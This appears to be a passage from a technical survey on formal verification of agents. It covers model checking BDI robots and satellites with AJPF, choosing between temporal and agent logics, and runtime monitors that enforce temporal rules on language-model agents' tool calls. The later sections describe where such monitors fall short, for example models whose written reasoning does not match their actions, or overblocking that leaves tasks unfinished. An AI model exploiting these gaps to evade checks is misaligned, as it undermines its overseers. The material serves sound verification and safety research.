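Suppose AJPF proves G (m → BEL clear) for the crossing robot, so it never moves unless it believes that the way is clear. The proof covers every sequence of sensor readings, but the robot can still hit someone:

| Step | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Person in the crossing (p) | no | yes |
| Sensor reports someone (s) | no | no |
| Robot believes the way is clear | yes | yes |
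| Robot moves (m) | yes | yes |

At step 1 the sensor misses the person, so the robot wrongly believes the way is clear. G (m → BEL clear) still holds, but G ¬(p ∧ m) fails. Satisfying the first formula shows that the robot's decision is consistent with its beliefs, but doesn't guarantee a safe outcome.

If the robot's belief were just a copy of the current reading, BEL clear would be another name for ¬s and would add nothing. It becomes useful when the belief also depends on memory, messages or inference. The requirement then splits into three parts:

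| Formula | Meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| G (p → s) | The sensor reports everyone | Tests of the sensor |
| G (s → ¬BEL clear) | The robot doesn't believe the way is clear when the sensor reports someone | Model checking |
| G (m → BEL clear) | The robot moves only if it believes the way is clear | Model checking |

Together they imply G ¬(p ∧ m). The middle formula is easy to forget, but without it, a robot could store `clear` once, never remove it, and still satisfy the last formula while driving at people its sensor had reported.

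The designer also has to be careful about where to put the negation. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* replaces the requirement G ¬bad with G BEL ¬bad, which it explains as the agent never believing that something bad happens. That explanation better fits the weaker formula G ¬BEL bad. If p means that someone is on the crossing, a robot with no information about the crossing doesn't believe p, so it could drive across and still satisfy G ¬BEL p.

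### Case studies with AJPF

The same study includes the earthquake robot mentioned earlier, which is programmed in Gwendolen and searches a three-by-three grid. AJPF proved that if the robot never believes it sees a survivor, it eventually believes it has visited all nine squares. An automatic theorem prover then showed that the robot will find the survivor if its sensors and motors work and the survivor stays in one square. If the survivor can move, this proof fails, because the robot and survivor might never be in the same square at once.

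A second robot lifts rubble off the survivor. Nobody can prove that it will eventually believe the survivor is free, because there may always be more rubble. The study instead proved that if the robot believes a survivor is at some position, it eventually either intends to free them or believes they are free. An intention operator is useful here because it expresses that the robot takes on the task, whether or not it can finish.

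The satellites in the study had to take up positions in a formation and cope with broken fuel lines. Their program existed before anyone planned to verify it. The checks ran on a laptop with a dual-core processor:

| What the agent eventually believes | Assumptions | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is holding its position | Planning and movement succeed, and no thruster breaks | 33 | 10 s |
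| It is holding its position | Planning and movement succeed, and only one thruster can break, always repairably | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| It is holding its position or has a broken thruster | Planning succeeds, and any of three thrusters can break | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| The four satellites are in line (belief of a separate lead agent) | All four respond | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| They are in line, whenever it has believed them to be in a square (lead agent's belief) | All four respond | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

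The analysis exposed errors that simulation and physical tests had missed. For example, the program had no plan for what to do if it was told of a broken thruster after the satellite had already aborted its manoeuvre, or if a repaired thruster broke again. The researchers added plans for both cases.

In a third case, a car's cruise control, researchers used AJPF to prove that the agent accelerates only if it believes it is at a safe distance from the car in front. Other researchers had already used a tool for continuous motion to prove that cars don't collide if they keep the distance given by a particular formula. If the software calculates that formula correctly, the two results together cover the agent's decision and its physical effect, much like the three formulas for the crossing robot.

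Dennis and colleagues also checked groups of agents that bid for tasks or at auctions. In one auction, the agents have 100, 150 and 200 to spend, and the first two can win only by pooling their money. The number of states grew exponentially with the number of agents.

Even small searches were slow. For two robots that collect and burn rubbish, AJPF took nine hours to explore 23,655 states, or about 1.4 seconds per state. An earlier project had translated a version of the program for another model checker, Spin, which explored 333,413 states in 65 seconds. Dennis and colleagues explain that AJPF is slow because each step of an agent involves many Java instructions, which it runs on a slow virtual machine. All these times are more than a decade old, so they are a poor guide to how long a current computer would take.

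### Adding probabilities

Several of the satellite results assume that plans always work, which can't be guaranteed on a real satellite. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (Izzo, Qu and Veres, 2018) replaces such assumptions with probabilities. Its architecture, the Limited Instruction Set Agent (LISA), simplifies a BDI language so that software can translate an agent program into a model for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. LISA treats goals as a kind of belief, because either can trigger a plan. It also handles all new events in the same reasoning cycle, so the model doesn't need to record which events are still waiting.

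The designer states how likely each percept is, how likely each action is to succeed, and what the typical delays are. If no two plans have the same trigger, the agent never has to choose, and the answer to every question about it is a single probability. If several plans can respond to the same event, PRISM finds the lowest and highest probabilities over all the ways of choosing between them.

Izzo and colleagues tested LISA on a boat that searches an area for mines. If the boat misses a spot, it can go back at once or finish the rest of the area first. PRISM calculated that the boat completes its mission within 100 steps with a probability of at least 0.6357, whichever it chooses. The model had 270,268 states and took 38 seconds to build, but calculating the probability took about two seconds. The boat could therefore run such calculations during a mission and pick the plan most likely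 to succeed. The accuracy of the results depends on the probabilities the designer supplies. In this model, for instance, human operators who have to decide about bad weather tell the boat to continue with probability 0.6.

For the crossing robot, suppose at each step there is a 1 in 10 chance that someone is in the crossing, independently of other steps, and the sensor misses one person in a thousand. The robot moves whenever the sensor reads clear. The probability of {p, m} is 1 in 10,000 at each step, and the probability of at least one collision over 1,000 steps is about 9.5%. The formula G (m → BEL clear) still holds with probability 1.

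## Choosing between plain temporal logic and an agent logic

If the robot stores the belief in a Boolean variable, `clear`, the designer can replace G (m → BEL clear) with G (m → `clear`), an ordinary LTL formula with the same meaning. Other requirements from the last two sections have no such equivalent. The designer therefore has to choose, for each requirement, between a plain temporal logic such as LTL or CTL, which describes only variables and time, and an agent logic, which adds operators for knowledge, belief, intention or ability.

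### The case for plain temporal logic

Anyone with access to the robot can read s and m from its memory or logs. A belief operator also needs a definition of what counts as a belief. In AJPF, the model checker for agent programs, each agent language determines what follows from an agent's stored beliefs, and Dennis and colleagues let a language's designer replace the default rule. For example, the GOAL robot's belief that the way is clear follows from two stored entries. It would not be a belief in a language that counts only stored entries, so the same formula can be true in one language and false in the other.

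Theories of intention differ even more. The robot facing a gate that may be locked can intend to get across under one theory but not under two others. Writing an LTL specification doesn't require choosing between these theories.

AJPF has no X ("next") operator, partly because it is often unclear what the next step of an agent program is. Whoever writes the language's interpreter decides whether a step is a single rule or a whole reasoning cycle. Without X, a designer can't specify in AJPF that the robot must move within two steps of a clear reading.

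Plain logics also have better tools. Dennis, Fisher and Webster (2018), in *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, connected AJPF to Spin, a general model checker that had been developed for more than thirty years. They had tested AJPF's own LTL algorithm against well-known pitfalls, but still had much less assurance that it was correct than they had for Spin.

### The case for an agent logic

Plain temporal logics such as LTL and CTL can't express whether an agent can ensure an outcome. For example, two models of a gate can have the same states and steps, but in the first the robot controls whether the gate opens, and in the second the environment does. Every LTL or CTL formula has the same truth value in both models, but ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ F open, which means that the robot can ensure that the gate eventually opens, is true only in the first.

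A defender of LTL can reply that a synthesis tool already answers this kind of question, since it determines whether the robot has a strategy for a given LTL formula. But it answers one such question at a time, and some requirements put one ability inside another. For example,

AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩ F stopped

requires that an operator be able to stop the robot from every state it can reach. Bulling, Dix and Jamroga, in *Model Checking Logics of Strategic Ability*, give another example, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ G ¬⟨⟨B⟩⟩ X p, which means that agent a can permanently prevent the group B from being able to make p true at the next step.

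Agent logics also suit requirements about why a system makes its decisions. When software replaces a pilot, people want to know whether it would make the same decisions as the pilot, given the same information from the sensors. After an accident or a near miss, investigators may need to know what information the system had received and what goals it was pursuing. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* gives both needs as reasons for building the decision-maker as an agent with explicit beliefs and goals.

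The formulas can also be shorter. A robot with ten Boolean variables in its local state has up to 1,024 local states, and K ¬p is true in those where the robot can rule out a person in the crossing. The designer doesn't have to list these states, or update the list when the model changes.

An agent logic may also make counterexamples easier to read. A trace that includes beliefs and plans shows whether the robot hit someone because it had wrong information or because it ignored correct information. This argument is weaker than the others, since a well-named Boolean such as `clear` gives much of the same help.

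### What each logic costs to check

The complexity of model checking depends on how one measures the model's size. An explicit model lists every transition between states, while a compact program describes each agent separately and leaves the tool to combine them. The twenty robots that illustrated state explosion have 60 local states in total but about 3.5 billion combined states. An algorithm that takes time proportional to the size of the explicit model can therefore take time exponential in the size of the program.

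The table combines results from Bulling and colleagues, Malvone's *The Impact of Strategies and Information in Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems* (2023), and *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* (2024). In both columns, the size includes the length of the formula. "No memory" means that an agent uses only its current local state, and "partial information" means that it sees only part of the whole state.

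| Logic | Agents | Explicit model | Compact program |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | – | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| CTL | – | P-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| CTL with knowledge | No memory | P-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| LTL or CTL with knowledge | Perfect recall | (k − 1)-EXPSPACE-complete | – |
| LTL or CTL with common knowledge | Perfect recall | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| ATL | Full information | P-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
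| ATL | Partial information, no memory | Δ₂ᴾ-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| ATL | Partial information, perfect recall | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| ATL* | Full information, perfect recall | 2EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-hard |
| ATL* | Partial information, no memory | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| ATL* | Partial information, perfect recall | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Strategy logic | Full information, perfect recall | Non-elementary | – |
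| Strategy logic | Partial information, no memory | PSPACE-complete | – |
| Strategy logic | Partial information, perfect recall | Undecidable | Undecidable |

P means that time grows polynomially with input size. PSPACE means that memory grows polynomially, though time may grow exponentially. Δ₂ᴾ lies between them and allows polynomial time when answers to NP problems take one step each. EXPTIME and EXPSPACE allow exponential time and memory, and 2EXPTIME allows doubly exponential time. For a non-elementary problem, no fixed number of stacked exponentials bounds the time. A "hard" problem is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and a "complete" problem also belongs to the class. A dash in the last column means that these works give no result.

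LTL is usually not much harder to check than CTL. Checking time is proportional to the model's size multiplied by the formula's length for CTL, or by an exponential in that length for LTL. Formulas are usually short and models large, so the model's size tends to account for most of the time in both cases. When the model is given as a compact program, checking is in the same complexity class for both logics. An LTL search can generate states as it needs them and keep only a few in memory. Adding knowledge operators for agents without memory makes checking little harder, because refuting K φ only takes a search for a reachable state where the agent has the same local state and φ is false.

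For agents with perfect recall, k counts nested K operators, and consecutive ones for the same agent count once. The formula G (m → K ¬p) has k = 1 and stays in PSPACE, like LTL. "The sender knows that the receiver knows the bit" has k = 2, which needs exponential memory in the worst case. Cohen and Lomuscio's *Non-elementary speed up for model checking synchronous perfect recall* shows that model checking is faster for positive specifications in a logic of knowledge and past time. These are roughly the specifications that require agents to know things but never require them to be ignorant, and checking them takes time polynomial in the size of the system, however deep the nesting.

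Checking ATL appears to take as little computation as checking CTL on explicit models, but the list of transitions can be enormous. If ten robots each have three moves, every state has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations of moves. On compact programs, ATL is easier to check with partial information than with full information, because each agent has fewer strategies. Suppose ten agents have two local states and two moves each. An agent that sees only its own state has four strategies, while an agent that sees everything chooses a move for each of 1,024 combined states and so has 2¹⁰²⁴.

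These are worst cases, and Jamroga warns in *Easy Yet Hard* that researchers can get different results for the same problem by setting it up differently, so the results often differ greatly from the computation needed in practice. The undecidable cases are more serious because no algorithm can solve every instance. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) proves this for ATL by building models that simulate Turing machines, so an algorithm for checking ATL would also determine whether any given machine runs forever. ATL* and strategy logic have the same problem because they can express everything ATL can.

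A designer can avoid undecidability by restricting either memory or information, as *Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems* (2022) explains. MCMAS restricts memory by considering only memoryless strategies. *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) restricts information instead, and shows that checking becomes decidable under hierarchical observation, where the agents can be ranked so that each sees everything the next one sees. A single robot meets this condition trivially, but two robots at opposite ends of the crossing don't if each has a camera the other can't access.

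Malvone recommends natural strategies as a compromise. A natural strategy is an ordered list of rules, such as "if you know the crossing is clear, move; otherwise, wait", and the agent follows the first rule whose condition holds. The formula limits the total length of the conditions. Checking ATL with these strategies is PSPACE-complete on explicit models, even if the conditions can refer to the past and the agents have partial information.

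### Translating beliefs and knowledge

Beliefs are the easiest to translate. AJPF doesn't allow temporal operators inside BEL, so every belief statement is true or false of a single program state. To export a program to Spin, AJPF lists the belief statements in the property, explores every possible run of the program, and records which statements are true in each state. It then writes a model with numbered states and a Boolean variable for each statement. For example, "Agent 1 believes `bad`" becomes `bag1bad`. Any LTL formula about the listed beliefs keeps its truth value, but the exported model omits the agent's plans and its other beliefs. If Spin finds a counterexample, the designer has to return to the program to see why the agent acted as it did.

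*Knowledge and the Logic of Local Propositions* (Engelhardt, van der Meyden and Moses, 1998) studies propositions whose truth depends only on one agent's local state. The robot knows ¬p in a given state exactly when some proposition ℓ local to the robot is true there and ℓ → ¬p is true in every reachable state. A designer can therefore replace K ¬p with a suitable ℓ and a proof that ℓ implies ¬p in every reachable state.

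Sometimes the K operator is unnecessary. In G (m → K ¬p), m is part of the robot's local state, so whenever the robot is moving, it is also moving in every reachable state that it can't tell apart from the actual one. If G ¬(p ∧ m) is true, nobody is in the crossing in any of those states, and the robot therefore knows that the crossing is clear. Conversely, whatever the robot knows is true, so G (m → K ¬p) implies G ¬(p ∧ m). The two formulas are equivalent, so a designer gains nothing by adding K to the safety requirement.

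The operator is more useful when the robot has to find something out. Suppose the designer wants the robot to learn eventually that the crossing is clear, if it stays clear. With and without K, the requirement is

G (G ¬p → F K ¬p)

G (G ¬p → F ¬s) ∧ G (¬s → ¬p)

In the plain version, ¬s is the local proposition. Its second half ensures that a clear reading gives the robot knowledge, so if the plain version is true, the version with K is too. However, the plain version also specifies how the robot must find out. Suppose the designer installs the early-warning sensor, which reports people one step ahead, and the robot remembers its previous reading. The version with K needs no change, but the plain version can fail because a person may be in the crossing when the current reading is clear. The designer has to notice this and replace s with the stored reading.

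If the plain version fails, the robot may still have the knowledge, because another ℓ might work. Two Boolean variables allow 16 local propositions, and ten allow 2¹⁰²⁴. A model checker for knowledge doesn't have to try them all, because it computes directly where K ¬p is true.

Requirements that an agent not know something are even harder to express. In the dining cryptographers protocol, a member who didn't pay must never know who did. No LTL formula over the protocol's variables can express this, because removing traces from a system never breaks an LTL requirement but can eliminate the alternatives that kept an agent ignorant.

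Raimondi, Lomuscio and Pecheur, in *Automatic Verification of Knowledge and Time with NuSMV*, translate the model as well as the formula into ARCTL, a version of CTL with labels on its steps. Some steps represent the passage of time, while others connect states that an agent can't tell apart. "The agent knows φ" becomes "φ is true after every step with that agent's label". The translation also covers statements that an agent doesn't know something. They tested it on the dining cryptographers using an extended version of NuSMV, a general model checker.

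Ability doesn't reduce to a variable in the same way. A designer could run an LTL check for each fixed strategy. This is practical for a memoryless robot that reads only s, because it has just four strategies, but a robot with five yes-or-no sensors has 2³², or about 4.3 billion. AJPF's exported models don't help with checking ability either, because their transitions don't record which agent took which action. Dennis, Fisher and Webster leave exporting models to a tool such as MCMAS as future work.

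### Timing the same program both ways

Dennis, Fisher and Webster measured the savings from exporting to Spin. Their test program, written in Gwendolen, assigns positions to four satellites and waits for their replies, which can arrive in any combination. The basic property was G ¬BEL bad, which means that the lead agent never believes something bad has happened. They then made the property harder to check by adding up to five conditions on the left of an implication. A typical condition was that whenever the leader believes it has told a satellite its position, it eventually believes that the satellite is holding that position.

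| Added conditions | AJPF alone | AJPF builds the model for Spin | Spin checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 min 20 s | 11 min 17 s | 4 s |
| 1 | 13 min 9 s | 13 min 4 s | 5 s |
| 2 | 15 min 27 s | 15 min 30 s | 7 s |
| 3 | 18 min 19 s | 18 min 18 s | 11 s |
| 4 | 22 min 14 s | 21 min 54 s | 16 s |
| 5 | Ran out of stack space | 22 min 3 s | 24 s |

Export saves almost no time when checking a single property, because AJPF still has to run the agent's Java program through every possibility, which takes nearly all the time. The belief operator itself is therefore not the reason agent model checking is slow. However, building the model takes longer when AJPF tracks more belief statements, and Dennis and colleagues found that the number of these statements mattered more than the complexity of the temporal formula.

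Exporting a model saves time when the designer reuses it. The sixth property contains all the belief statements in the other five, so the designer could check all six on one exported model. Building that model and running the six checks would take about 23 minutes by these figures, whereas AJPF alone took about 80 minutes for the first five and failed on the sixth.

Exporting the model also has drawbacks. If the property is that something eventually happens, AJPF can stop following a run as soon as it does, but a model meant for several properties has to include the rest of the run. A developer who needs official certification may have to get both Spin and AJPF approved, which can be expensive. Still, the exported model comes automatically from the program that will run. Someone who writes a separate model by hand can avoid the slow Java exploration, but has to show that the model matches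 the program.

The same method can export models to PRISM, the probabilistic model checker. In one example, a drone's radar detects only 90% of impending collisions. AJPF checked the drone's decisions and proved that it eventually takes evasive action if it believes a collision is coming. PRISM also accounted for the radar's errors and calculated a probability of 0.9 that the drone eventually takes evasive action when a collision really is coming.

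### Three questions, in order

1. Does the requirement mention what the agent knows or believes, why it acted, or what it could have ensured? If not, LTL or CTL is enough. If it does, the designer should first try to remove the operator, as in G (m → K ¬p). Requirements such as "the operator can always stop the robot" will keep theirs.

2. Can someone inspect the state that makes the statement true? For a belief, this could be an entry in the program's belief base. For knowledge, it is the agent's local state together with the model's reachable states. For ability, the designer has to know who controls each variable and what each agent can see. If nobody can identify what in the robot counts as an intention, a proof about its intentions shows nothing about the robot, and the designer should write a requirement about its actions instead.

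3. Will the tool finish? If the requirement involves several agents with perfect recall and different information, the designer can give each one a fixed amount of memory and use a tool such as MCMAS. If that is still too slow, the designer can choose a rule for each robot and use LTL to check whether those rules work. A successful check proves that the robots can meet the requirement, but a failure shows only that these particular rules don't.

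## Specifying agents built on language models

In a GOAL or Gwendolen program, anyone can look up whether the crossing robot believes that the way is clear. If a language model makes the robot's decisions instead, it receives text, such as an operator's instructions and the latest sensor report, and returns text, which may include a request to move. The model computes its output using billions of numbers, and nobody has agreed which of them, if any, amount to the belief that the way is clear. A designer also can't read a rule like m = ¬s from these numbers, so a model checker has no decision rule to search.

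### A component that may output anything

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, treat the language model as a function from strings to strings and assume nothing about which string it returns. Around it are the tools, which store data and act on the world, and a program called the runtime, which connects the two:

1. The runtime gives the model all the text so far.
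2. The model returns new text. If this contains no tool call, it goes to the user and the session ends.
3. Otherwise, the runtime extracts the tool's name and arguments.
4. The tool runs, possibly changes its stored data, and returns a result.
5. The runtime adds the result to the text and goes back to step 1.

The agent, as defined earlier, includes only what the designer decides. Here, that means the runtime, perhaps with the tools. The language model is part of the environment, as is the user, although most people would call the model the agent.

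For the crossing robot, let a be true when the model outputs a request to move. If the runtime passes the request on exactly when the sensor is clear, then m = a ∧ ¬s, and G (m → ¬s) holds whatever the model outputs. But GF ¬s → GF m doesn't follow, because the model may never output a request to move. To prove it, the designer has to assume that if the sensor is clear infinitely often, the model outputs a request at infinitely many of those moments. Only tests of the model can support that assumption.

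The same split applies to other agents of this kind. If only a tool call can break a requirement, the runtime can always meet it by refusing every call. Requirements that something eventually gets done usually depend on the model.

### Tool calls as a trace

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, record each tool call as a name, arguments, a result and a position. The trace is finite and leaves out the "thought" that the model writes before each call. Suppose a customer-service agent can look up a customer by email address, read an order and return an order. One session might go like this:

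| Position | Tool | Argument | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `find_user` | Ana's email address | Ana |
| 1 | `get_order` | Order 17 | Ana's order, delivered |
| 2 | `get_order` | Order 23 | Ben's order, delivered |
| 3 | `return_order` | Order 17 | Accepted |

The shop has two requirements. The agent must authenticate the customer before it reads an order, and after returning an order it must read an order record again to check the change. Let `find`, `get` and `return` be true at the positions where the agent calls the corresponding tool. In LTLf, the requirements are

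¬`get` W `find`

G (`return` → F `get`)

W ("weak until") is like U, but it is also true if the left side always holds and the right side never does. The authentication formula is true because `find` is true at position 0. The checking formula is false because no `get` follows the return at position 3. Another call to `get_order` would have made it true, so the violation becomes definite only when the session ends.

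AgentLTL, Elkoussy and Perez's language, has operators for such rules. Before(`find_user`, `get_order`) compares the first call to each tool, so it is true here. It is false unless the agent calls both tools, so an agent that answers a question about opening hours without reading any order breaks the rule. The designer can avoid this by applying the rule only if the agent calls `get_order`.

The other requirement is easier to get wrong because the paper defines Called as true if the tool appears anywhere in the trace. Its truth doesn't depend on the position, so F has no effect in G (Called(`return_order`) → F Called(`get_order`)). That formula is true of this session although the agent never checked the return. The designer needs a custom predicate that takes the position into account, which AgentLTL allows.

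AgentLTL can score a finished trace or check each call before it runs. The runtime can refuse only calls that definitely break a rule, such as reading an order at position 0. It can't refuse the return at position 3, because the agent might still check it afterwards.

Neither formula rules out position 2, where the agent reads Ben's order after authenticating Ana. This read is a fault because of who owns order 23, and the trace does not include that information before the call.

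### Tying calls to stored data

Kamath and colleagues' system, Agent-C, adds the missing information. Each event in its trace also contains values that the runtime reads from the tools' stored data just before the call, using functions supplied by the tool developers. The authentication rule can then require that, for every order the agent reads, an earlier lookup succeeded and returned that order's owner. Position 1 passes, and the runtime refuses position 2 before Ben's order reaches the model.

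To check a proposed call, Agent-C translates the rules and the trace into first-order logic. It then uses an automatic solver to check whether the trace, with the new call added, could continue in a way that satisfies the rules. If not, the model has to produce a different call. When the model tries to finish, the solver checks whether the trace may end there. If an obligation is outstanding, such as the check after a return, the session ends in an error state. Kamath and colleagues prove that every run that ends normally complies with the rules, but a run that ends in error may violate them.

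The solver checks satisfiability, which is weaker than realizability. Suppose the agent must issue a refund after every return, and a manager must approve each refund first. The solver allows the return because the manager approves in some continuation. If the manager then refuses, the agent can no longer comply.

The proof also assumes that nothing else changes the tools' data. If an employee can edit an order between the check and the call, the guarantee no longer holds.

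The rules themselves can still be too weak. One policy in the tests allows refunds only to the original payment method or "an existing gift card". The formula accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", so another part of the system must check that the card already exists. Other rules require the customer's explicit approval, which is normally given in the conversation and so doesn't appear in the trace. The researchers therefore added a tool that records the approval. The agent calls this tool itself, so the record can be wrong, just as the crossing robot's s can be wrong about p.

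Some faults happen between calls. A script might create a forbidden folder that a later step deletes, so neither the log nor the final state shows the fault. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents…*, therefore record the relevant parts of the environment at every event. They then turn the finished run into a model with a single path and check LTL formulas on it with nuXmv, a general model checker. This method detects the folder only after the run has finished, and a pass applies only to the recorded run.

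### A host agent and its sub-tasks

*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) presents two models for systems with many agents. In its example, a user asks for a budget and a $1,000 investment. A host agent splits the request into sub-tasks, and other agents gather market data, calculate the risk and make the investment. The first model describes the host agent, including its language model, its list of available agents and tools, and the part that schedules sub-tasks. The second describes the life cycle of a sub-task, which moves between states such as "ready", "in progress", "failed" and "completed".

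They state 16 properties of the host and 14 of the life cycle, mostly in CTL. Two of the host's are

AG (request → AF response)

AG (invoke → validated)

These require that every request eventually get a response, and that the host use only agents and tools that have passed validation. The three designs differ in what they describe and what they can promise:

| Design | State | Boundary | Promise |
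|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLTL | Tool calls with their arguments and results | The model is outside, and the runtime sees its calls | A verdict on each finished run, and optional refusal of calls that definitely break a rule |
| Agent-C | The same, plus selected data from the tools | The model is outside, and the tools' data is inside | Every run that ends normally complies |
| Host-agent framework | The stage that each request and sub-task has reached | The host is inside with its language model, and other agents and tools are outside | Properties to check once someone has a model of a real system |

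With the language model inside the host, several properties depend on the model eventually doing something, such as working out what the user wants or drawing up a plan. No runtime can guarantee these properties if the model may output anything. The runtime could guarantee some response to every request, for instance by sending an apology after ten failed attempts. It can also enforce the rule about validation, although Allegrini and colleagues assume that the validation works.

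Some of the properties conflict when a sub-task fails permanently, which can happen because the life-cycle model has a permanent error state. Suppose the market data never arrives. One property lets a sub-task start only when everything it depends on is complete, so the risk calculation can't start. Another requires every sub-task in the plan to start eventually. A third lets the host respond only after starting every sub-task, so it can't tell the user what went wrong, although the user is supposed to get a response. Unless the host draws up a new plan, the system will violate at least one property. Letting the host respond once every sub-task has either started or become impossible would fix the third property, and the second needs the same exception.

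Another property is meant to require that a response always remain possible, but its formula, EF response, requires this only in the initial state. AG EF response would require it in every reachable state. Model checking a small example would probably have exposed this mismatch, but Allegrini and colleagues argue for their design in prose and report no such check. They leave deriving models from real code to future work.

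### What the experiments found

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on twelve kinds of procedure, such as loops and branches, that needed between 2 and 50 tool calls. The tools did simple arithmetic and had names like `tool_a`, so a model couldn't guess the procedure from them. Each model did 360 runs per setting. The compliance score is the weighted share of rules that a run satisfies, with the most weight on the order and number of calls.

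In the "warn" setting, the runtime blocks a call that breaks a rule but allows the call if the model repeats it. In the "stop" setting, it ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

| Model | Correct answers | Full sequence in order | Score, unchecked | Score, warn | Score, stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.9% | 62.2% | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.4% | 15.3% | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
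| Kimi-K2.6 | 82.8% | 45.0% | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.6% | 11.9% | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 50.8% | 29.2% | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43.3% | 68.6% | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 32.5% | 11.1% | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |

The first two columns are for unchecked runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always got the right answer but rarely made the calls in the required order. Qwen3-Next-80B followed that order more often than any other model but gave a wrong answer more than half the time. Testing only final answers would miss both patterns. However, the rules came from one correct run of each task, so models also lost points for harmless changes in the order of steps.

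Warnings raised the score of five models, but raised the share of correct answers by only about two percentage points on average. Elkoussy and Perez also used the score as half of the reward when training a small model, Qwen3-4B. The model's share of correct answers on the whole benchmark rose from 13.4% to 57.2%, and its score rose from 0.562 to 0.775. Training on a formula makes a model more likely to satisfy it but does not guarantee that the model will satisfy it on the next run.

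Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, in which a language model plays a customer of a shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks). A task counts as a success only if the agent finishes it and follows the policy.

| Model | Tasks | Followed the policy, unrestricted | Success, unrestricted | Success with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Shop | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
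| GPT-5 | Shop | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Shop | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

With Agent-C, every agent followed the policy on every task. The design more or less ensures this if the formulas match the policy, so the success rates are more informative. They rose in every row, and rose most for the weakest model. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may break fewer rules without help. Agent-C increased Qwen3-32B's time per task by about 44%, from 333 seconds to 480.

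Agent-C can back up to the start of a bad call and generate it again if the model's weights are public, but it has to repeat the whole request with a commercial model. On the shop tasks, the small Qwen3-8B succeeded 42.1% of the time when Agent-C backed up and 36.5% when it repeated requests.

Writing the rules for such tasks doesn't take long. *Soteria* (2026), a newer system that combines verified planning with run-time checks, was evaluated on three sets of tasks. Turning each set's policies into formulas took a few hours, mostly spent reading the policy and checking machine-generated output.

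### Blocking actions and finishing tasks

A runtime that blocks every unsafe request can leave the crossing robot parked forever, and it can likewise keep software agents from finishing their tasks. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah and Sah, 2026) tested two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench's shop and airline tasks. Its checks stopped up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

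Dantas and colleagues, whose 2026 survey covers 38 studies, call this the most consequential single-study finding in the field. They also rate its certainty "Very Low", the lowest of four ratings, which means the true figure is likely to be substantially different. They chose this rating because the finding comes from one study of one narrow kind of task and has no confidence intervals. Seven of the nine main claims they rated got "Very Low", including the claim that run-time checks can achieve full compliance in closed domains.

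Agent-C's results suggest that the 5% figure isn't a general limit. Even Qwen3-8B did far better with Agent-C on the same benchmark, by a similar measure of success. One likely reason is that Agent-C makes the model look for a permitted call instead of only refusing the bad one. Its rules also draw on the tools' data. But the cause is uncertain because nobody has tested the two systems on the same model with the same rules.

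Refusing a call can also do harm. Elkoussy and Perez point out that stopping an agent halfway through a transaction may leave data in an inconsistent state. If a transfer withdraws money from one account and then deposits it in another, a rule that blocks only the deposit leaves it in neither account. The designer needs a rule that covers the whole transfer, such as one that prevents the agent from starting until all the steps are permitted.

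The alternative is to check the whole plan before the agent starts. According to the survey, this can cover every run of a workflow, but only if the workflow is finite and fixed in advance. Language-model agents usually decide what to do as they go. Checks at run time can handle such agents, but can't assess actions the model hasn't generated yet. None of the 38 studies combines full coverage with plans made during the run.

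### Why belief and intention rarely appear

Temporal logic is the most common formal basis in the survey, used in 13 of the 38 studies. The others use planning languages, theorem proving, graphs and automata, probabilistic models or informal methods. The survey has no category for logics of belief or intention. These counts are approximate, because a repeat of the search found ten eligible studies that the original search missed.

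The main obstacle is the one that Rao and Georgeff's logic faced, since nothing in the program fixes the belief worlds. To ground BEL `clear` in a language model, someone would have to find a part of its internal state, or of its text, that meets three conditions:

- People can read it at every step.
- A fixed rule determines when it means that the way is clear.
- The model's actions depend on it, so that changing it changes what the model does.

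Without the last condition, G (m → BEL `clear`) could be true even if the model's decision to move had an unrelated cause. An intention would also have to persist from step to step.

The model's written thoughts are readable, but they are ordinary sentences, so someone still has to decide which propositions they express. The set-up also doesn't ensure that the next call follows from those thoughts. For example, a model could write that it will wait for the pedestrian and then issue a call to move.

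Knowledge is easier to ground, because the text the runtime gives the model can serve as the agent's local state. The agent then knows who owns an order if the owner is the same in every reachable state in which the model receives that text.

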